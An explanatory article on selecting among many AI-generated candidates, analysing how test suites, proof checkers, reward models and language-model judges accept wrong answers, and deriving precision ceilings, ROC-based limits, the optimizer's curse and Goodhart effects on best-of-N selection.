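# Selecting from many AI-generated candidates: what tests, proof checkers, reward models and language-model judges catch and miss

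## What does it mean to select from many candidates?

A language model draws its output at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give a different answer on every run. Developers use this by running a model many times on one task and submitting only the attempt that a checking procedure selects. Names for this practice include repeated sampling, best-of-N and test-time scaling, and it is now a standard way to raise accuracy in mathematics, programming and long software tasks. A candidate is one complete attempt, such as a program, a proof, an answer or a text. The generator is the model or agent that writes the candidates. The checker, which many papers call a "verifier", is whatever accepts, rejects or scores them. The generator may write ten candidates or ten thousand, but the user usually receives one, so the benefit of generating more depends on how well the checker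 selects.

### One task, four programs

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that prints the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The generator writes four programs, so N = 4. The checker runs every program on two test lists and compares the printed text with the expected text. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list containing only 5 should give 5.

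| Candidate | What the program does | Tests | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list and prints one middle element, even when there are two | Pass | No |
| B | Sorts the list and averages the two middle elements when it has to | Pass | Yes |
| C | Prints the middle element without sorting | Fail | No |
| D | Finds the right median but prints 2.0 where the test expects 2 | Fail | Yes |

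The last column shows the ground truth, which is whether a candidate does what the user wanted, as established by something better than the checker under study. Here a careful reader can work it out. In experiments it usually comes from a larger hidden set of tests or from a known answer. Program A is a false accept and program D is a false reject. The false accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts, and precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Both are one in two here, but only by coincidence. Adding ten more programs like C would lower the false accept rate to one in twelve and leave precision unchanged.

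There are two common rules for choosing what to submit. Under accept/reject selection, the system submits any candidate the checker accepts, so it is equally likely to submit A or B. Generating programs one at a time and submitting the first that passes is equivalent. Under top-score selection, which is what "best-of-N" usually means, the checker scores each candidate and the system submits the one with the highest score. If the score is the number of tests passed, A and B tie. A score that favoured short code would probably rank A first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the same distinction between accepting candidates one by one and ranking them in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, and they acknowledge that usage in the field blurs it.

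Neither rule can select a correct candidate from a pool that has none. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) uses this to bound accuracy. Let Y be a label, unavailable to the selector, that is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. The submitted candidate comes from the pool, so its Y cannot exceed the largest Y in the pool. Averaged over tasks, accuracy after selection therefore cannot exceed coverage, the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct (also written pass@N). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. More sampling raises the first probability but does not reliably raise the second.

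Real pipelines do more than run two tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the system that the company entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each subtask, a version of the o1 model with extra training on code wrote 10,000 candidate programs. The same model then wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators passed it. It ran the candidates on 256 such inputs and grouped together those whose outputs agreed on all of them. Programs that agree can still be wrong, so the system then ranked the groups using a learned score, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public tests. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit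 that human contestants face.

Those submissions earned 213 points out of 600. Fifty random picks would have averaged 156, so selection added nearly 60 points. But when OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and did no selection, the score rose to 362, just over the gold-medal threshold. The pool therefore contained the programs needed for gold, but the selection pipeline missed many of them. The contest was also forgiving, because entrants keep their best score over all submissions, while most uses allow only one.

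A stronger generator can make up for crude selection. OpenAI's later o3 model scored 396 on the same problems by submitting the 50 candidates, out of 1,024, on which it had used the most computation. o3 had also learned to test its programs against slow but simple solutions while writing them, so the generator did part of the checking. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses a similar proxy for correctness, ranking the candidates within each group of programs by the length of the reasoning behind them.

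### Four kinds of checker

Checkers differ in what they take as input and in what a favourable verdict means, which is often less than people assume.

A test suite runs a program on a list of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected outputs for those inputs. Program A passed because the tests didn't include the inputs on which it fails. Suites vary in strength, and programming benchmarks often publish a few tests while keeping others private for grading. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) treats the public tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, as one checker and the private tests as another. It uses both sets together as the strongest checker and the ground truth.

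A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement, which is a claim written in the checker's own language, and a proof in the same language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the axioms used. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, which never accept a wrong candidate, and class unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect. The oracle label is right for proofs of the formal statement, but the kernel doesn't check whether that statement means what the original question meant.

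A reward model is a neural network that takes a task and a candidate and returns a number. Its developers train it on human preferences between answers, or on answers labeled right or wrong. A high score means, roughly, that the candidate resembles answers that raters preferred or that were labeled correct. The model doesn't run code or prove anything, and its scores can be wrong on material unlike its training data.

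A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) give the judge a task description, two attempts and a list of criteria, and it rates the correctness of each attempt from 1 to 20. A high mark means that the model approved of the attempt. Standard judges that return a single whole number gave both attempts the same mark in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues therefore average all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This finer score separates more pairs but, as they point out, contains no new information about the attempts.

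Majority voting is the usual baseline and needs no tests, proof checker, reward model or judge. The system extracts the final answer from each candidate and submits the most common one. This takes little computation and works for questions with a short answer, but it is of little use for programs or essays, where two correct candidates rarely match.

### How fast coverage grows

If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then each is wrong with probability 1 − p and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is what remains:

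coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Iyengar applies the formula to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model's average solve rate is 27%. If every problem had that solve rate, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%, but using each problem's measured rate gives only 61%.

The shortfall arises because some problems are much harder than others. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Suppose instead that it solved half the problems 54% of the time and never solved the other half. Its average solve rate would still be 27%. Ten tries would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage couldn't exceed 50%, however many more tries the model got. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The miss rate, (1 − p)^N, is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average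 across problems is at least its value at the average p. The simple formula uses the average p, so it gives an upper bound on real coverage.

How much the growth slows depends on the hardest problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that each individual problem follows the formula, with misses falling exponentially. But when enough problems have solve rates close to zero, the average over a benchmark falls far more slowly. Misses then shrink like N^(−b), where b depends on how densely the solve rates cluster near zero. Under the equal-difficulty formula with p = 0.27, a little over two further tries halve the misses. Under a power law with b = 0.5, each halving requires quadrupling the total number of tries.

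### The gap between coverage and selection

The experiment that made this gap well known, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem from models that current systems far outclass. Its headline result was on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from solving 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. The best single-try system at the time solved 43%. However, the benchmark's own tests were used both to pick the winning candidate and to grade it, so the 56% measures coverage. A user would get that much only with a checker as good as the grader. The grading was also flawed, since 11.3% of the problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate. On another benchmark, CodeContests, the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct for 35 of 122 problems.

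For mathematics word problems, which come with no such tests, Brown and colleagues tried three selection methods: majority voting, choosing the sample with the highest reward-model score, and voting weighted by reward-model scores. On MATH, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. In Iyengar's reanalysis of the released samples, coverage similarly reaches 98% while majority voting stays near 43%.

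Voting selects the most common answer, so a correct answer that turns up five times in 10,000 adds to coverage but doesn't change the result. Bay and Yearick show that as N grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, so accuracy settles at the share of problems where that answer is right. Where it is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model made 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, coverage climbed to 88%, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

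That is still well above the accuracy of a single attempt, which is about 27%. Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half the attempts. Voting solved more than 20% because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes.

A checker that examines each candidate does not have to rely on how often an answer appears. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They judged more than 90% of the chains sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved, so the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. Yet the reward model in their experiment did not pick them out.

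The numbers have changed with newer models, but the gap remains. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, coverage at five tries exceeds single-try accuracy by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Fable 5.1. In the same paper, two smaller models judged pools of 128 of their own candidates in mathematics, code and puzzles. Even with the paper's proposed scoring method, selection levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Repeated judging made the rankings steadier, but some wrong candidates kept outscoring correct ones. Selection can work better with smaller pools. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that selecting among three attempts recovered about 70% of the gap between one try and the best of three on part of BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches.

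In all these cases the generator had already produced a correct candidate, but something kept the checker from finding it. In the median example, the incorrect program A passed the same two tests as the correct program B. Sampling a thousand more programs from the same generator would have produced more copies of both. If a checker keeps accepting some wrong candidates, success has a limit, called the precision ceiling, that more sampling cannot remove.

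## How do a checker's errors limit the gain from more candidates?

Three rates determine the precision ceiling: how often the generator is right, how often the checker accepts correct candidates, and how often it accepts wrong ones. A short calculation with these rates explains most of the experimental results in this section.

### The success formula

Take a single task. The generator solves it with probability p on each try. The checker's true accept rate, the share of correct candidates that it accepts, is t, and its false accept rate is f. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability

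a = tp

and the checker accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose the system draws candidates one at a time and submits the first that the checker accepts. For it to submit a correct candidate on try k, the checker must reject the k − 1 candidates before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and the k-th must be both correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding these products up from try 1 to try N gives a geometric series, and its sum is

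success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a random pick from all the accepted candidates. The factor on the right is the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s, the precision, doesn't depend on N, so the probability of success can approach it but never exceed it. The derivation assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, and it counts a run with no accepted candidate as a failure.

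A checker that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect candidates has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. For this checker, the table gives the chance of each outcome on a task that the generator solves on 20% of tries and on one that it solves on 1%.

| Candidates | 20% task: correct | 20% task: wrong | 20% task: none accepted | 1% task: correct | 1% task: wrong | 1% task: none accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
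| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 7% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0% |

On the 20% task, a is 0.19 and s is 0.23, so the ceiling is 83%, and ten candidates are enough to get most of the way to that ceiling. On the 1% task, a is 0.0095 and s is 0.059, so the ceiling is 16%. A hundred candidates for that task include a correct one 63% of the time, but the system usually submits a wrong one because the checker tends to accept a wrong one first.

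Odds make the difference easier to see. Dividing the chance that an accepted candidate is correct by the chance that it is wrong gives

(t/f) × p/(1 − p).

The checker multiplies the generator's odds by t/f, which is 19 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. If the false accept rate f is about as large as p, and both are small, roughly half of the accepted candidates are wrong even when the checker never rejects a correct one. Whether a false accept rate is low enough therefore depends on how often the generator succeeds. A checker with a 5% rate is adequate for tasks the generator solves half the time but close to useless for tasks it solves once in a thousand tries.

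False rejects do less damage than false accepts. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and a low t only means the system needs more tries. If f is above zero, lowering t alone reduces the ceiling. Halving both t and f leaves the ceiling unchanged, but the system then needs about twice as many candidates to approach it.

With few candidates, the effect of false accepts can be too small to notice. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N times f, averaged over tasks, compared with the same checker without false accepts. With two candidates on the 20% task, the success rate is 33.6%, against 34.4% for a checker with the same t and no false accepts. With ten candidates, the rates are 77% and 88%.

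### Easy and hard tasks together

On one task, an extra candidate can't lower the chance of success under accept/reject selection. It matters only if the checker rejected all the earlier ones, and then it adds a chance of submitting a correct one. Precision doesn't change either, so a candidate accepted after 99 rejections is as likely to be correct as the first would have been if accepted.

Over a mix of tasks, the share of wrong submissions can still rise. If a system faces equal numbers of the two tasks in the table, 31% of its submissions are wrong with one candidate per task. That share rises to 39% with ten candidates and 51% with a hundred. Most of the 20% tasks produce an accepted candidate within ten tries, so later submissions come mainly from the 1% tasks. About three quarters of the submissions gained by going from ten candidates to a hundred are wrong.

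Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated this with real answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small model from 2023, to 128 MATH problems. The model's average solve rate was 1.3%. The system had an average of 16 tries per problem and cycled through the problems, dropping each one once the checker accepted an answer. With an error-free checker, it solved 14.6% of the problems. With a false accept rate of 1%, it solved 13.6% and accepted wrong answers on another 15.4%. At a rate of 5%, it solved 12.7% and accepted wrong answers on 79.4%, so 92% of the problems would have appeared solved from the checker's verdicts alone.

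Giving every problem exactly 16 tries would have been somewhat less bad. A problem that the model never solves would then have a 56% chance of producing an accepted wrong answer. In Bae's simulation, each acceptance also freed tries for the remaining problems, which were increasingly ones the model could never solve. With a checker that rejected 20% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, the model solved 11.2% of the problems and submitted nothing on the rest.

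### Degrading a checker on purpose

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of checker errors by randomly flipping a perfect checker's verdicts. A base model with 1 billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and a random pick was correct 20.9% of the time. A program that compared each answer with the known solution raised best-of-32 accuracy to 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 32. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when 10% of the program's verdicts were flipped and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped. At 50%, where the verdicts carry no information, it was 21.1%. Majority voting, which needs no checker, scored 45.5% on the same answers, considerably better than the checker that was wrong 30% of the time.

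The success formula predicts a smaller loss than the measured one if every question is assumed to have the average solve rate. Flipping 10% of verdicts means t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so with p = 0.209 the ceiling is 70%, well above the measured 53.1%. As with coverage, the average solve rate gives too high a figure when questions vary in difficulty. The 23% of questions with no correct answer among the 32 score zero whatever the checker does. On questions with one or two correct answers, the checker accepts about three wrong answers, which usually outnumber the correct ones.

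Hou also tried a checker that tested only whether an answer followed the required format, and it reached 21.3%, no better than chance. When the same model answered GSM8K's test questions with the same prompt, 94.2% of its answers had the right format, and 75.9% had the right format but the wrong content. Keeping only the well-formatted answers would raise precision from 18.3% to 19.4%. A format check measures format with perfect reliability, but its t/f is barely above 1, so it hardly changes the odds.

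Random flips are easier to correct than real errors. If each flip is independent, running the checker three times and taking the majority verdict cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes. A fixed test suite normally gives the same verdict on a program every time, and different judges also share errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of all wrong answers to MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

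### Can a weak generator catch up with a strong one?

Some hoped that repeated sampling would let a cheap model with enough tries replace an expensive one. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that come with a few tests each. They used those tests as the checker and took as ground truth HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger sets of tests that other researchers had written for the same exercises. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

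A weak model's accuracy has a ceiling of a/s, the share of its checker-passing programs that are correct. If a/s is below p, the strong model's accuracy on a single unchecked try, the weak model can't match the strong one, however many candidates it generates. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of test-passing programs that were correct rose steadily with a model's single-try accuracy, and that several weak models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy.

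The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct, and stronger models had a larger advantage on these tasks. The wrong programs that passed were also less likely than correct ones to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length.

So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. In real software it is often worse, because somebody has to find the bug. Let a correct submission be worth 1 and let a wrong one cost c. On a single task, the k-th candidate then adds, on average,

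(1 − s)^(k − 1) × (a − cf(1 − p)).

The second bracket doesn't depend on k, so each further candidate helps a little if the bracket is positive and hurts if it is negative. The best N on a single task is therefore either zero or as large as possible. Sampling is worthwhile when the ceiling is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 80% if it does four times as much harm.

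An intermediate number of candidates, N, can be best when the system can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval using two kinds of task. Each program is correct with probability 0.87 on the easy 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the hard 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Once the tests have rejected two programs for a task, the probability that the task is hard is 97%. A third program is then not worth trying if the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a correct one, so the best N is 2. If the penalty is twice the reward, the best N is 1. If it is ten times the reward, the best N is zero, meaning it is better not to use the model.

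The measured curves were similar. At a cost of 4, the best N was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. At lower costs, the best N varied more. The share of wrong submissions rose steeply with N for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best N could be much larger. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

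These models are all old. The strongest, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and others, such as Vicuna and CodeGen, are older. The inequality applies to any pair of models and any checker that accepts some wrong candidates, but we would need new tests on harder tasks than short Python exercises to learn whether a particular cheap model today can match a particular expensive one.

### Do strong generators get more wrong programs past the tests, or fewer?

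Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models are more likely to produce wrong programs that pass. Iyengar reanalysed the programs they released and found what seems to be the opposite. The HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, more accurate models tended to have higher false accept rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The result on MBPP was similar.

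Both findings can be right because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues divide the number of wrong programs that pass by the number of all programs that pass, while Iyengar divides it by the number of all wrong programs. The following example uses Iyengar's false accept rates and two generators that each write 10,000 programs, with invented solve rates of 10% and 85%. It assumes that the tests accept every correct program.

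| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| False accept rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 135 | 465 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 5.2% |

The strong generator's wrong programs pass about 21 times as often, but its odds of writing a correct program are 51 times as high, so its accepted programs are more reliable. Precision improves from one generator to the next whenever the odds of a correct program grow by a larger factor than the false accept rate.

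A likely reason for the higher false accept rate is that strong models make smaller mistakes. A small test suite always catches a program that crashes on every input, but usually misses one that fails only on an empty list. The higher rate matters most on tasks that are hard even for the strong model. If the 31% rate held on a task that the strong model solved once in twenty tries, only 15% of its accepted programs would be correct. With the weak model's rate of 1.5% and the same solve rate, 78% would be correct. These rates are benchmark averages and may be quite different on any one task, but they are a good reason not to assume that a new generator has the same false accept rate as an old one.

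For checkers that give scores, part of the problem is calibration. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. A pass/fail test suite can't be corrected this way because it has no threshold.

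### Why small experiments don't predict large ones

A checker that gives scores has one pair of t and f for each threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct candidates and more wrong ones. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the checker accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

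Making a checker stricter usually raises t/f, the share of correct answers it accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts, but it can also mean rejecting most correct answers. Bae set thresholds for two reward models on MATH-500 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved less than 30% of the time. At a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong answers, a Qwen reward model accepted 54% of correct ones, a ratio of about 11. At a stricter threshold that accepted 1% of wrong answers, the ratio rose to 15, but the model rejected 85% of correct answers. For InternLM2 Reward 7B, the ratio stayed below 2 at both thresholds, so being strict gained almost nothing.

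Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that accuracy on a given question depends only on the solve rate p and the checker's ROC curve. This holds both for accepting the first candidate that scores above a threshold, where accuracy is the precision a/s at that threshold, and for submitting the highest-scoring candidate.

For top-score selection, write T(f) for the true accept rate at the threshold where the false accept rate is f. A randomly drawn candidate scores below that threshold with probability

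ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f)).

The system fails if the highest score belongs to a wrong candidate. There are N candidates that this could be, each is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Adding up over the possible scores of the wrong candidate gives

success = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(f)^(N − 1) df, with f running from 0 to 1.

For N = 2, this simplifies to a gain over a single candidate of p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the whole ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. As N grows, raising ψ to a high power makes everything negligible except the part of the curve where ψ is close to 1, which is the bottom-left corner. In the limit, only the curve's slope at the origin matters, which is the value t/f approaches at the strictest thresholds. Putting this slope into the ceiling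 formula gives the limit for both top-score selection and ever stricter thresholds.

Two checkers can perform equally well with two candidates but very differently with fifty. Suppose p = 0.2. Checker A gives a high mark to 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Checker B gives a high mark to 60% of correct candidates and to no wrong ones. All other candidates get a low mark, and the system breaks ties at random. Both checkers have an area under the curve of 0.8.

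| Candidates | Success with checker A | Success with checker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 36% | 38% |
| 10 | 49% | 75% |
| 50 | 50% | nearly 100% |

Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger version. For any checker whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of candidates n, a second checker exists that has practically the same accuracy up to n but approaches 100% beyond it. A third also matches the first up to n, but its accuracy then falls to zero. The fall to zero requires a curve that isn't concave, for example because the very highest scores go mostly to wrong candidates. With a concave curve, top-score accuracy never declines as N grows, but it is still impossible to tell early on whether accuracy will level off or keep rising.

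The team tested the theory by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and having Qwen3 and Llama models score them, and the formulas predicted accuracy closely. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every checker up to N = 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter checker and a 32-billion-parameter one did equally well with few candidates, but the larger one did better with more. A developer who had compared them on two or three candidates per question would have seen no reason to use the larger one.

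Dorner and colleagues also found that stopping at the first candidate above a threshold beats top-score selection for the same average number of candidates, provided the curve is concave. The threshold rule stops early when a good candidate turns up and keeps drawing when none does, while top-score selection always draws all N. The advantage shrinks as N grows. The threshold rule is also awkward to run in parallel, and the amount of computation it needs is harder to fix in advance.

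These proofs concern forecasts from the accuracy curve alone. Measuring the checker's errors directly provides more information. Iyengar estimated solve rates and checker error rates from 32 labelled candidates per task, then used the success formula to forecast results for up to 8,192 candidates. With a simulated checker, the forecasts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early success curve. With the real public tests of CodeContests, the gap was smaller, with average errors across several sample sizes of 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. For top-score selection among attempts at real software issues, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3, but that comparison covered only up to 16 attempts. At larger N, the outcome depends on the few wrong candidates with the highest scores, and a small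 labelled sample may not contain any of them.

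## Why can the highest-scoring candidate get worse as the pool grows?

When a system selects the highest-scoring candidate, adding a candidate can lower the chance of success on a single task, because a wrong answer with a higher score can replace a correct one. Under accept/reject selection, an extra candidate never lowers that chance. How often a correct answer is replaced depends on which candidates get the very highest scores, and a checker that is excellent on average can still misjudge those candidates.

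### One polished failure in a hundred

Suppose 30% of the candidates for a task are correct and score 8. Another 69% are ordinary failures, which score 4. The last 1% are polished failures, which are wrong but have features the checker rewards, so they score 9. The checker is very good by the usual measure, which is how often it scores a random correct candidate above a random wrong one. It does so 98.6% of the time, because 69 of every 70 wrong candidates are ordinary failures.

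Iyengar gives a formula for top-score selection when scores fall into a limited number of levels. Take one level, and let R be the share of candidates that score at or below it and Q the share that score below it. All N candidates score at or below the level with probability R^N, and all score below it with probability Q^N. The highest score in the pool is therefore at exactly that level with probability R^N − Q^N. Multiplying by the level's precision and adding up over all levels gives the probability of success. In the example only level 8 contributes, and its precision is 100%, so

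success = 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no polished failures, and the second is the chance that it contains only ordinary failures. The last column of the table shows the result when the system instead picks at random from the candidates that score at least 8.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, top score | Success, random pick from scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
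| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 64% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | almost 0% | 97% |

Picking the top-scoring candidate succeeds most often with a pool of ten. By then nearly every pool contains a correct candidate, so further sampling mostly adds chances to draw a polished failure, and one is enough to take the top score. The random pick does far better with the same scores because it ignores the difference between 8 and 9, which is misleading here. Of every 31 candidates that score at least 8, 30 are correct, so its success rate approaches 97%.

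Iyengar proves the general version. As N grows, top-score selection approaches the precision of the highest level that any candidate reaches.

### Why ordinary accuracy figures miss the problem

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the same effect using ranks. Order all the candidates a generator might write for a task from the lowest score (u = 0) to the highest (u = 1), and let C(u) be the share of candidates at rank u that are correct. The best of N random candidates has rank u with density Nu^(N − 1), so

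success = ∫ C(u) × Nu^(N − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. In the example, C is 0 below rank 0.69, 1 between 0.69 and 0.99, and 0 above 0.99, so the integral is again 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

Gui and colleagues prove that the success curve can't change direction more times than C does. If C never falls, as when the ROC curve is concave, success never falls. If C rises and then falls, success does the same or falls from the start. Stretching or squeezing the scores without reordering them doesn't change success, because the formula uses only their order. For example, scoring polished failures 8.1 instead of 9 would leave the top-score column unchanged.

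A rare defect in a checker can go unnoticed until the pool is large. If two checkers differ only in how they rank the top fraction d of candidates, their success rates with a pool of N candidates differ by at most N times d. If only one in 10,000 candidates were a polished failure, the success rate would still be about 90% with a pool of 1,000 but would drop to 37% with a pool of 10,000. Checking a small sample by hand can also miss the defect. A developer who labels 32 candidates has a 72% chance of seeing no polished failures even when they make up 1% of the pool.

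### The optimizer's curse

Many checkers give finely graded scores, and candidates such as essays or designs vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. A common model for these cases is

score = true quality + error.

Choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors as well as good candidates, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if the errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where managers estimate the value of several projects and choose the highest. If three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it averages about 2.

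The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by 0.54 on average; the original paper reported 0.22. If they are three standard deviations apart, the manager picks the best option 98% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.07.

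Selection can still improve quality when the winning score is inflated. Suppose each score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then quality and half is error. The best of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, those averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so quality about doubles even though the gap between score and quality grows by the same factor.

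Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In this example the correction halves every score, which gives the user a more realistic estimate of the winner's quality but leaves the same candidate in first place. It can change the winner only if some scores need more correction than others.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The steady gain in that example depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The reason is easier to see with right and wrong answers again, where a correct candidate has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0. A candidate with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is correct equal the generator's odds multiplied by the ratio of the frequency of an error of s − 1 to the frequency of an error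 of s. This ratio corresponds to t/f in accept/reject selection, but applies to a single score.

The table gives the probability that a candidate is correct under three kinds of error, for a generator that is right 20% of the time.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 53% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, where each extra unit of error is 2.7 times rarer | 40% | 40% | 40% |
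| Power law, where the density of an error t falls as 1/t³ | 67% | 33% | 23% |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a score of 5 almost certainly belongs to a correct candidate. If errors follow a power law, an error of 20 is nearly as common as an error of 19, so a score of 20 shows that the error was huge but gives almost no information about whether the candidate is correct.

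*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is mainly about training against a reward model, but these two theorems concern picking a random candidate from those that score above a rising threshold.

Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent. In the first, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates above it returns to the average for all candidates, so the gain from selection vanishes. This theorem also assumes that quality has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, because if brilliant candidates are as common as huge errors, a huge score may well be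 deserved. In the second theorem, the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, as with normal error, and quality has no upper limit. Average quality above the threshold then grows without bound as the threshold rises.

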